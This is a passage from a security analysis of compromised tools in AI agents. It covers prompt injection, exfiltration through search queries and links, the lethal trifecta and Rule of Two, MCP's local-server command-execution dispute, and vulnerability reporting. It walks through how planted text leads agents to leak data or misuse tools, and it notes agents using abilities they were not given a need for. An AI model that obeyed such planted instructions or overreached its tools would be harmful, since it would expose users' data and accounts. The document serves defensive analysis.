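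Jia and colleagues tested this trade-off on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three versions of it that other researchers had trained to resist injection. When the attack targeted the user's request, the original model chose the malicious tool 43% of the time. Two of the trained versions, StruQ and SecAlign, reduced this to 8% and 10%, but the quality of the arguments they wrote for honest tools fell from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. The third, Meta-SecAlign, lost less quality but still chose the malicious tool 42% of the time.

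The researchers conclude that StruQ and SecAlign look safer mainly because they have become worse at using tools. Their own figures only partly support this. The rate at which SecAlign chose the malicious tool fell by more than three quarters, while its rate of choosing the correct tool in ordinary tasks fell only from 18% to 17%. A model that picks the right tool less than one time in five is also a poor guide to what leading models could do. The test shows that some early attempts at hardening made models worse at using tools, but it doesn't show that hardening must always do so.

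Making a model immune to prompt injection would help most against compromised remote tools, because they depend largely on what the model sends them. A remote tool could still misuse data it legitimately receives or return false facts. Immunity would help less with local tools, because the attacker could put the harmful actions directly in the tool's code.

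## What a compromised tool can read, change and send

An attacker who controls a tool gains only the access held by the tool's code or by the agent that reads its text. Taking over a tool that looks up train times achieves very little if the agent has no other tools and the tool's code runs in an empty container, but the same attack becomes serious if the agent can also open the user's mail.

### Three properties and the losses they permit

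The damage a compromised tool can do depends mostly on three properties. Access to data covers everything the agent or the tool's program can read. Power to change state is the ability to alter something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Outbound communication is any way information can leave the system.

| Property | Loss it permits | Example with the meeting agent |
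|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Disclosure, if the data can also get out | A stranger receives the user's diary |
| Power to change state | Damage, or an action the user didn't want | The agent cancels a week of appointments |
| Outbound communication | Delivery of stolen data, and messages in the user's name | Maya receives a fraudulent request from the user's address |

An attacker needs access to data and a way to send it out in order to steal it, but can do damage with only the ability to change state. For example, an agent can delete a folder it has never opened on a machine with no internet connection. Some tools have more than one of these abilities. Sending an email carries information out and also changes the recipient's inbox, and a tool that runs commands on the user's machine can usually read data, change state and send information out.

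*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a system for restricting the code that agents write, divides the harm in a similar way. It says that a harmful prompt injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger an ability the agent was never given. The second category is too narrow, because planted text can also make an agent delete the wrong file using an ability it was meant to have.

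### Breadth and reversibility

Two agents can share all three properties and still offer an attacker very different rewards. One reason is the breadth of their access, meaning how many records, accounts or people it covers. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of needlessly broad access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A compromised tool in the calendar bot could expose the meetings of a whole company.

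An agent can affect more than its own permissions suggest. Goel describes a development agent that runs in a sandbox but can start automated jobs that build and release software. Those jobs run outside the sandbox, often with credentials for live systems, so the agent can indirectly change things it can't reach from inside.

The other reason is reversibility, meaning whether somebody can restore the earlier state and how hard that is. A user can recover an overwritten document from its version history but can't take back a diary that has reached a stranger. Stolen passwords are a partial exception, because their owner can make them worthless by changing them. Damage also becomes harder to reverse the longer it goes unnoticed. Someone will probably notice a deleted spreadsheet the same day, but if a tool slowly corrupts one, the last clean backup may be gone before anyone notices.

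### Reading tools that send data or mislead

A web search tool can send data as well as read it, because each search sends a query to another company's server and the model can put private text in the query. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram demonstrated this with Notion, a program for notes and documents whose agent had a search tool. When a user asked for a summary of a PDF, text hidden in the file led the agent to send out a client list in a web search. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects this and many similar cases.

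Other channels are even less obvious. In July 2026 Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to open, although Anthropic had restricted which addresses the model could visit. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened a message, images in it could pass data to an outside server. A tool's purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether it can send data out. A better test is whether anything the model chooses can affect what an outsider sees.

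A tool that only reads can also mislead without sending anything, like the calendar tool that misreported when Maya was free. If a document reader alters one figure in a contract and the user signs it, she has taken an action that the tool could not take itself. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests, does not remove this risk. In a help page quoted by Willison, OpenAI acknowledges that planted text could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

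An agent's memory is another borderline case. If an agent whose tools can only read keeps notes between sessions, a false note from one session can affect what it does in a later one. Memory should therefore count as state, even though saving a note changes nothing outside the agent's own system at first.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule of thumb: an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Prompt injection can lead such an agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

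Willison was particularly worried about MCP because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Each tool may be acceptable alone, but the user may complete the trifecta by adding one more. He argued that model vendors can't protect users from combinations the users assemble themselves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on the trifecta in October of that year. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

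- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
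|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | A separate condition | Property A |
| Access to data | A separate condition | Part of B |
| Power to change state | Not included | Part of C |
| Outbound communication | A separate condition | Part of C |

Meta's main example is an email agent that receives spam containing planted instructions. To remove one property, the developer could let the agent read mail only from trustworthy senders, keep it away from real data, or have a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient.

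A compromised tool supplies the untrusted input itself. Limiting the email agent to messages from close friends doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that fetches them, since the tool can return any text under a friend's name. An agent that uses tools from outside suppliers should therefore count as having property A from the start. Under the Rule of Two, it can then have B or C without supervision, but not both. Under the trifecta, it can have access to private data or outbound communication, but not both.

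If the compromised tool runs on the attacker's server, each call is also outbound communication, so what the attacker can steal depends only on what private data the model can put in the arguments. Meta allows an exception in which an agent browses the web without private data, then permanently turns off communication before opening internal systems. This works only if the agent also stops calling remote tools.

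Neither rule was designed for attacks that use malicious code. The postmark-mcp package, for example, copied emails without any planted instructions. In such attacks, the three properties apply to the tool's own process, whatever the agent's other tools can do.

### Objections to the two rules

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person may cause a serious loss without meeting all three conditions. Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and praised the Rule of Two for also covering changes of state.

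Willison then objected to the diagram in Meta's version, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that one pair, untrusted input and the power to change state, can cause harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

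Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. A developer can easily check whether an agent can write to a folder, but deciding whether that folder is a sensitive system takes judgement. A shared folder of meeting notes, for example, may seem unimportant until someone relies on a false entry in it.

The rule is also hard to apply because many useful agents need all three properties. An assistant that handles a user's mail has to read messages from strangers, see the inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where a human check would be disruptive or ineffective, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking. In Anthropic's test of this with 1,053 paid developers, which Willison discusses, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among the others they were approving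 during a session.

Another objection is that improvements in models are making both rules unnecessary. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code for Anthropic on 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where an AI classifier checks the agent's actions. An Anthropic employee suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the company's post on the results.

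Willison replied that he wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second malicious package. A compromised tool makes this kind of attack possible. The test may also be too small to rule out successful attacks. If the 720 attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios, and those were a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with about 4% of possible scenarios working. The results weaken Willison's 2025 claim that such an agent is easy to trick, but there is still a case for limiting what it can reach.

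### An agent with five tools

Suppose the agent that arranged the meeting with Maya now has five tools. The calendar and documents are on the user's machine, and each tool's program runs in a restricted process that can do only what the table lists. Many real tools have far wider permissions.

| Tool | Data it can read | What it can change | How it can send information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reader | The user's appointments | Nothing | None |
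| Document reader | The user's documents | Nothing | None |
| Web search | Public web pages | Nothing | Search queries |
| File editor | Files in one folder | Files in that folder | None |
| Mailer | Nothing | Recipients' inboxes | Messages to anyone |

No tool in the table can steal a document on its own. The document reader can't send anything, and the mailer can't open documents. The agent can open a document and send its contents, because it can copy text from one tool's results into another tool's arguments.

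Let $A_i$ be the set of things the agent can do by calling tool $i$, and let $P_i$ be the set of things that tool's own program can do. If an attacker controls tool $k$, the most the attacker can reach is

$$R_{\text{text}} = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \cdots \cup A_5, \qquad R_{\text{code}} = P_k.$$

The expression for text doesn't depend on $k$. If the model obeys, planted text in any of the five tools can lead it to use all the others. The expression for code depends only on the compromised tool. Both expressions are upper limits, since the model may refuse and the code may fail.

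A compromised web search tool could do far more through the agent than with its own permissions. Its program can read only public pages and the queries it receives, so malicious code in it could collect little beyond the user's searches. But its results could lead the agent to email the user's documents to a stranger. A reviewer who rated the tool only by its own permissions would probably call it low-risk.

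Goel calls this a composition risk, because each call may be acceptable on its own while the sequence is harmful. In another part of his GPT-5.1 test, the agent ran scripts that sent secrets out in all ten undefended runs. In a separate scenario, the agent used a command-line tool in four of ten runs, although it needed only to read and write files. This suggests that an agent may use abilities it doesn't need even when no attacker is involved.

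### Removing or moving the mailer

Removing the mailer may not be enough to stop documents from leaving. The next table shows what a compromised calendar reader could still cause if the model obeyed the text the tool returned.

| Set-up | Documents could leave by | Files could change |
|---|---|---|
| All five tools in one agent | Email or search queries | Yes |
| Mailer removed | Search queries | Yes |
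| Mailer and web search removed | No route | Yes |
| Mailer in a second agent that accepts free text | Email or search queries | Yes |
| Mailer in a second agent that accepts a fixed form | Search queries | Yes |

Removing only the mailer still lets stolen data leave through the search tool. Removing both stops the theft, but the agent can still overwrite files and give the user false answers. The user also has to email Maya herself, because the agent no longer can.

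Moving the mailer to a second agent keeps this function, but the benefit depends on what the first agent can ask the second to do. If the first agent can send any request in free text, it can pass on planted instructions. The second agent may then send a document to the attacker because the request came from an agent it trusts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can spread to the first, and it recommends strict controls on handoffs.

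A fixed form is much safer. Suppose the second agent accepts only the name of one of 50 colleagues and one of the 80 half-hour slots in a working week, then writes the invitation itself. There are 4,000 possible requests, so each can carry at most

$$\log_2(50 \times 80) \approx 12 \text{ bits},$$

which is less than two characters of ordinary text. Even that goes to a colleague. An attacker could still have the agent invite the wrong person or choose a bad time, but could not use the form to send out a document.

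Separation also limits the damage from a compromised mailer, because the mailer's text enters only the second agent's context, which contains no documents. This protection fails if the mailer's confirmations return to the first agent as free text, so they need a fixed form too.

*Trident* (2026) uses a similar separation inside one system. A planning model chooses the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted data and answers in a format fixed before the call. In one example, a caterer's email contains an instruction to pay a particular account. The planning model never reads the email, but a false account number could still pass through the fixed format.

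### The chance that at least one tool is compromised

Each extra tool may let an agent do more, but it also gives an attacker another way in. If every tool had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one compromise among $n$ tools would be $1-(1-0.005)^n$, or 2.5% for five tools and 9.5% for twenty. The 0.5% is only illustrative, because no study has measured the actual rate. The shares of malicious skills in public registries can't supply it, since they count listings at one time and don't measure how often a tool already in use turns harmful.

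For prompt injection, the relevant probability is that at least one tool is compromised, since text planted in one tool may be enough to use the abilities of all of them. Under these assumptions, a user who connects fifteen more tools that she rarely needs would raise that probability nearly fourfold.

Real tools are not independent, because many rely on the same software. In an extreme case, each tool's whole 0.5% risk comes from one library that all twenty use. The chance that at least one tool is compromised then falls from 9.5% to 0.5%, but any compromise affects all twenty. The average number of compromised tools per year is 0.1 in both cases.

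A shared library may instead add to the risks the tools already have. If each of twenty tools keeps its own independent 0.5% and the library adds another 0.5%, the chance of at least one compromise is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{21} \approx 10.0\%.$$

The total hardly changes, but it now includes a small chance of losing everything at once.

This matters most for the code route. In the five-tool example, malicious code in the document reader alone can't send the documents anywhere, and malicious code in the mailer alone can't open them. If one bad dependency puts the attacker's code in both, the reader might pass the documents to the mailer through a shared folder, and the mailer could send them without involving the model. LiteLLM was a shared dependency of this kind.

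### The purchasing agent as a confused deputy

Companies give agents combinations of tools similar to those in the five-tool example, but with much more at stake. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of the compromised purchasing agent, the organisation gave the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to avoid delays. It checked these permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents gradually came to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions.

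The agent has all three properties. It can read contracts, change them, move money and write to outsiders. Its access is also broad, and a completed payment may be hard to reverse.

When an attacker uses this agent as a confused deputy, the payment system finds the agent's credentials valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

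A person inside the organisation can exploit an agent in the same way. Goel describes an agent that developers use to find source code and that has company-wide credentials. A developer who can't open a private project might ask the agent to fetch the project's contents, and someone who steals that developer's account can do the same.

The guidance doesn't specify whether the attacker in the purchasing scenario uses code or text. Text from a tool with no financial access might still lead the agent to approve a payment. For a code attack to work, the tool's program would need access to the agent's credentials or the financial system. Separating the programs would therefore block the code attack but not the text attack. The scenario is invented, so it shows how the damage could grow but not how often this happens.

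In a second scenario, a customer support agent uses a scheduling component from an outside company and checks the component's permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old approval, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds. Checking each request would give the organisation a chance to notice the scheduling tool trying to access customer accounts, which it has no reason to do.

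### What 177,436 tools can do

These combinations would matter less if most agents only looked things up. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined how the supply and use of tools changed from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used a language model to remove entries that were not real servers. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

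The model also sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to their download counts on npm and PyPI.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so users downloaded the average action tool much more often than the average tool of other kinds.

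General-purpose tools, which work in open environments such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tools that can act made up 94% of these downloads. General-purpose tools are hard to limit by purpose. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but a browser can read a page, fill in a form, buy something or download malware.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads that Stein could locate were in the United States. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but finance was an exception. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

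Developers also increasingly used AI to write the tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 28% of the servers, which supplied 36% of the tools. Among new servers, the share with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of all AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for visible traces, such as an AI co-author's name or a coding agent's configuration file, so unlabelled help was missed. Because one trace is enough to count a server, the figures don't show how much of the code AI wrote or whether a person reviewed it.

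Download data are a limited measure of use because they count installations rather than calls. A tool that someone installs once and uses all year may count less than one that an automated system reinstalls every day. The data also leave out remote servers, private copies and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. Stein cautions that they may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

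The method also counts each server installation as one use of every tool on that server. A browser server with twenty action tools therefore adds twenty times as much to the total as a server with one, even if the agent uses only one tool from each. Part of the rise in action tools could come from the popularity of servers that split their work into many small tools.

Stein's groups don't match the three properties exactly. Stein classifies internet search as perception, although a query can send data out. The action group combines file editing with email, and the study doesn't record whether an action is reversible, which Stein suggests adding in later work. The study also doesn't show which tools people connect to the same agent, so it doesn't establish how many agents have all three properties. It is good evidence that agents are gaining the power to act, but only indirect evidence of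 how much a typical compromised tool could reach.

### OpenAI's Dots

Consumer agents now combine these abilities for people who have never installed a tool server. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's Dots, which are personal agents in ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan.

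OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the user's connected apps. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. A dot with access to the user's mail can therefore read private data, change state and communicate with outsiders. It is also exposed to untrusted text in web pages and incoming messages, so it has all three properties in the Rule of Two before any of its tools is compromised.

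OpenAI limits what a dot may do on its own. Users can set their own rules, a separate check runs before a dot acts, and the user must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. These limits fit Meta's exception for supervised agents, at least for those purchases.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which the user makes one decision, after the dot has done all the reading. The dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. If a compromised tool had supplied a false price or a false address for the claim, the user would be approving a request that already contained the error.

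## Why the model's developer may not know of a weakness

A model's developer writes few of the tools people connect to the model, and people don't have to tell the developer when they connect one. If such a tool has a weakness, the developer may be among the last to learn of it.

### Who can see and change what

Six parties usually affect what a tool can do in an agent. One is the operator, the person or company that runs the agent and decides which tools to connect.

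| Party | What it can normally see | What it can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and the text sent to the model if it hosts the model | The model and the filters around it |
| Agent-program developer | Its own code and users' bug reports | Default permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing |
| Tool author | The tool's code, and the calls it receives if the author hosts it | The tool's code and description |
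| Dependency maintainer | The shared code, but rarely a full list of who uses it | The shared code and its default settings |
| Registry | Publishers' accounts, listings and sometimes install counts | Which tools it lists |
| Operator | Which tools are connected, their permissions and local logs | Connections, permissions and the versions of local tools |

When a developer hosts its own model, it processes the tool descriptions and results that enter the context, so its logs may hold evidence of prompt injection. It has no such logs when people download the model and run it themselves. The developer cannot see a tool's side effects in either case.

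Registries often check packages less than users might assume. OX Security, a software security company, submitted a harmless test package to 11 registries, and nine accepted it without a security review, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

One company can also have several of the roles in the table. Anthropic trains Claude, makes the agent program Claude Code and created MCP, so as a protocol designer it may learn of a weakness that it would never have found by testing its model.

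### Four reasons for not knowing

Sometimes nobody has found the flaw yet. The developer of mcp-remote, for example, shipped a serious bug in many releases before JFrog disclosed it.

In other cases somebody upstream knows, but the warning doesn't reach the people who need it. On 11 January 2026, OX told Langflow's maintainers about a way to take over its servers, and they acknowledged the report 66 days later, on 18 March. Some delay before publication is deliberate, because announcing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers. But a known problem may also never get a public record. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Google telling OX that the weakness in Gemini CLI was a known issue with no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) and no fix planned soon.

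A user may also add a tool after the developer has finished testing the model. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that OX analysed 15,465 server listings from three public registries in September. Testing a model with each would be a large job. Text from one tool can affect how the model uses another, so the developer would need to test pairs too, and that many listings would give about 120 million of them.

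Finally, a remote tool can change without notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what is new in the July revision, an application is notified of changes to a server's list of tools only if it has asked for such notices. The notices don't cover changes to the program behind the list. A remote tool's owner can also change. OX found that over 2% of the 5,095 hostnames it analysed, or more than 100, no longer led to a server, and that some were for sale. A buyer could put a new server at an address that agents were already set up to use. OX describes this as a risk but reports no case of it.

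More testing would help with undiscovered flaws, and faster warnings would help with known ones, but a developer can't use either to predict how a remote server will behave later.

### What a safety evaluation can establish about other tools

A safety evaluation can estimate how often a model follows harmful text, but it can't inspect the code of a tool that wasn't there. Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker controls a tool, $m$ the probability that the tool's text gets the model to do harm, and $d$ the probability that its code does harm without the model. If the attacker tries both routes and they succeed independently,

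$$P(\text{harm}) = q\,[1-(1-m)(1-d)].$$

The evaluation estimates only $m$, and only for the kinds of text the testers tried. The tool and the way the operator runs it determine $q$ and $d$. Suppose $q$ is 0.5% and $d$ is 90%. Improving the model until $m$ falls from 10% to zero then lowers the total risk from 0.455% to 0.45%. If the operator confines the tool's program so that $d$ is zero, the same improvement lowers the total risk from 0.05% to zero.

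Results for text carry over to new tools to some extent. A model that resisted planted instructions in hundreds of varied tools will probably resist similar ones in a new tool. But Kan and colleagues found that the agent program also matters, so a developer that tests its model in its own program learns less about how the model behaves in someone else's.

Anthropic doesn't treat the model's judgement as a guarantee either. OX connected a malicious server to Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. The server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another permission prompt. In OX's paraphrase, quoted by Muncaster, Anthropic replied that this was documented behaviour and that detection by the model is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". A newer model might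 have refused the second request, but the permission would have been just as broad.

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from its analysis. A company that connects Claude to this server therefore can't get a full assessment from Anthropic's evaluation and HashiCorp's threat model alone, and would have to test the model and server together.

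### The dispute over MCP's local connections

MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) are code libraries for building agent programs and tool servers. To start a local server, an SDK takes a command from the application's settings and runs it. In April 2026, OX Security argued that this was a security flaw in the design. According to its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the SDKs run any command they receive, in every programming language they support. If the command starts something other than a tool server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

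This does little harm when a user enters a command for her own laptop, because she could run it there anyway. But when a website lets visitors fill in the settings, the command runs on the website's server, which a visitor can then take over. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had a single application and a local server in mind. Many of the products OX examined had moved well beyond that.

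OX first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users enter the command for a tool server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a framework for building agents, but traced the cause to the MCP SDK underneath. GPT Researcher passed the command to the adapter, which passed it to the SDK, which ran it. A developer who used only the adapter might never have looked at the SDK's code.

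The same default caused different failures in different products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the interface of Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted local ones. OX used this to run commands on Letta's live systems. The attack on Langflow required no login, and although its makers had designed it for local use, OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text could make the agent add a local server to its own settings, and the editor started that server without asking the user.

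OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. VentureBeat points out that OX extrapolated the 200,000 from the servers it found. Downloads are an even weaker measure, since many products include an SDK without letting outsiders choose the command. The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms. OX also lists ten affected products with CVE numbers and marks three as patched. Two of the ten share a number, probably by mistake. OX sells protection against the weakness, which is a reason to be cautious about its estimates but doesn't undermine the demonstrations.

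### Anthropic's answer

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes Anthropic as telling OX that the report wasn't a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic had not made a public statement when VentureBeat covered the dispute, so its side is known mainly through OX.

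User permission is a reasonable answer for Cursor, where a person has to accept a change to the settings. It doesn't fit Langflow, where a stranger could supply the command, or Windsurf, which didn't ask for permission. For those products, Anthropic's case depends on its other claim, that developers must validate what they pass to the SDKs. LangChain said much the same about applications built on its adapter. FastMCP, another toolkit, also replied that the specification calls for launching a program.

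VentureBeat gives a stronger technical argument for Anthropic's position. Whoever controls the settings file already has the authority to run programs on that machine, and the local connection exists to launch programs. A restriction would either break this function or move the problem into whatever program the SDK could still launch. OX's own results support the claim that the problem would move. Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed the limit in one step by using a permitted program. This counts against a list of allowed commands, one of the changes OX wanted Anthropic to make.

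### What changed afterwards

Nine days after OX contacted it, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters for local servers. The researchers said the update "didn't fix anything". The current summary in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says a malicious local server can already run code "by virtue of being run" and that the SDK's local connection is not a sandbox. Operators who want to isolate a server must do so themselves.

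The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance covers a situation closer to the Langflow case. It says the local connection is "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that if a service starts servers on request, an attacker can use a flaw in a web page to take control of the whole machine. It recommends that developers of such services sandbox the programs they start and require extra authorisation for dangerous commands, but the SDK doesn't enforce this.

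Delimarsky (2025) proposed the consent rule for one-click installation in July 2025, before the dispute began, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. The rule leaves the core protocol unchanged.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification could have included a larger change, since it broke compatibility in several other ways. But none of its listed changes restricts the launch command, and the application still starts the server without checking what it is starting. The main SDKs have close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a default in them can spread very widely.

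Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the MCP revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar view from the internet company Akamai, which also says the revision removes some older risks.

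### An inherited flaw in langchain-core

LangChain's maintainers accepted and fixed a weakness, CVE-2025-68664, in its base package, langchain-core. The package can turn objects in a program's memory into text and later rebuild them. It marks LangChain's own objects with a reserved key. Before versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, two functions failed to neutralise that key when it appeared in a user's data, so the program could later treat the data as a genuine LangChain object.

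BeyondMachines' *Critical LangChain serialization flaw enables secret extraction and arbitrary code execution* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and says attackers could extract secrets from the program's environment and possibly run code. It tells developers to treat all model output as untrusted data. An application could be vulnerable even if its own code was sound and its author had never heard of the two flawed functions. The developer of the model inside that application would have had even less reason to know about the weakness.

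The repair was much simpler than in the MCP dispute. LangChain's maintainers corrected the shared code once, and every application that installed the new version got the fix. With MCP, the developers of each product that lets outsiders reach the launch command have to find and close the opening themselves, and developers of new products can repeat the mistake.

### Does not knowing remove responsibility?

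A developer who didn't know of a weakness may deserve less blame for the harm it caused. But someone still has to fix the weakness, and ignorance is a poor excuse if the developer could easily have found out. Langflow's maintainers, for example, could have learned of OX's findings by answering OX's messages. Responsibility should therefore also depend on who set the default, who could have discovered the problem with reasonable effort, and who can fix it.

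By these measures, a model developer usually has little responsibility for a flaw in someone else's tool. It didn't choose the tool's settings, it can't inspect every tool, and it can't release a corrected version. If someone runs an OpenAI model in Langflow, an attacker can take over the server without sending the model any input. The developer is more responsible when the attack works by manipulating the model, as in Windsurf, or when the developer also makes the agent program. Anthropic's position also differs because it wrote the original SDKs and has known of OX's complaint since 7 January.

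Protocol owners can reach more products with one change than anyone else. Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argues that a mistake repeated across so many independent products is no longer just a developer's mistake. Breaking the local connection would be a drastic way to prevent it, and the Flowise result shows that a list of allowed commands may not work. OX also suggested a milder change, in which developers would have to switch on an option with an alarming name before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. This would warn developers who didn't realise what the SDK could do, though it wouldn't stop careless ones. The project could phase it in, since its new policy gives developers at least twelve months before it removes an old feature. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation before OX made contact, so responsibility for such changes now falls on the project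 as well as on the company.

Developers of tools and agent programs have information that the SDK lacks. Langflow's developers knew that visitors could reach its settings page, whereas the SDK receives a command with no indication of who wrote it. Under the July revision, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the model an identifier to pass back. Model Context Protocol prohibits servers from accepting this identifier as proof of who is calling, and a developer who forgets that check could let one user open another's cart. Against this line of argument, OX says that "developers are not security engineers". The objection has force because so many new servers show signs of AI help, and the people publishing them may not have read all of the code. However, it supports safer defaults more than it supports excusing developers.

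**Operators** decide which tools to connect and how much those tools can reach. Somebody had put more than 900 copies of a program designed for local use on the public internet. OX advises operators to keep such services off the internet and run them in a sandbox, which would limit the damage even from flaws nobody has found. But operators couldn't have installed a fix for Langflow before one existed, and they can't read the code of a remote tool. It's fair to hold them responsible for the access they grant, but much less fair to expect them to find flaws in software they didn't write.

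All three groups in the MCP dispute have something to fix. The strongest criticism of the protocol's owners is that they saw the same mistake in product after product and still kept a risky default, without a warning in the SDK. But developers are still responsible if their product lets strangers choose which programs its servers run.

### Component lists, advisories and incident reports

A component list, also called a software bill of materials, records the packages in a program and their versions. An advisory describes a known flaw and usually names the versions that have it. By comparing the two, an operator can find an inherited weakness that nobody has mentioned to her. If her list includes langchain-core 1.2.4, she can learn from the advisory that she needs 1.2.5.

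Automatic matching is less reliable than this example suggests. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 23 December 2025, but analysts didn't add structured data on the affected versions until 13 January. They listed the product as "langchain", and OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* lists it under its GitHub repository, but the package users need to update is langchain-core. A scanner that searches these entries for that exact package name could miss the vulnerability.

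An advisory also depends on someone accepting that there is a flaw. All the CVEs in OX's list are for products built on the MCP SDKs, not for the SDKs themselves, because Anthropic regards the behaviour as intended. An operator who finds an SDK on her component list therefore won't learn from those CVEs that the SDK runs any command it receives. This default is dangerous if her application lets outsiders supply the command, and the component list doesn't record whether it does.

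Some software is outside the reporting system by design. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its example servers describes them as educational and not ready for production. The project doesn't accept vulnerability reports for them, so a company that copies one into a live product shouldn't expect an advisory if the server has a flaw.

According to the Model Context Protocol project, when someone reports a flaw in one of its official SDKs, that SDK's maintainers check whether the others share it and try to release the fixes together. Developers of products built on the SDKs still have to notice the advisory and update.

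Incident reports can describe what an attacker did, how long a harmful version was available and which passwords users need to replace, none of which a component list can show. But they come after the damage, and they may contradict each other. LiteLLM's maintainers and PyPI gave very different times for the same attack, so a user who read only one account could have been wrong about whether she had installed a bad version.

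For a remote tool, the operator's component list can include little more than a name and an address. The July revision recommends that servers identify themselves with each result, but whoever runs the server writes that identification, so an attacker could leave it unchanged. A supplier can publish a component list for its own server, but a customer cannot directly check whether the list matches the program now running. If somebody bought one of the lapsed hostnames OX found, every entry on the customer's own list could still be correct.

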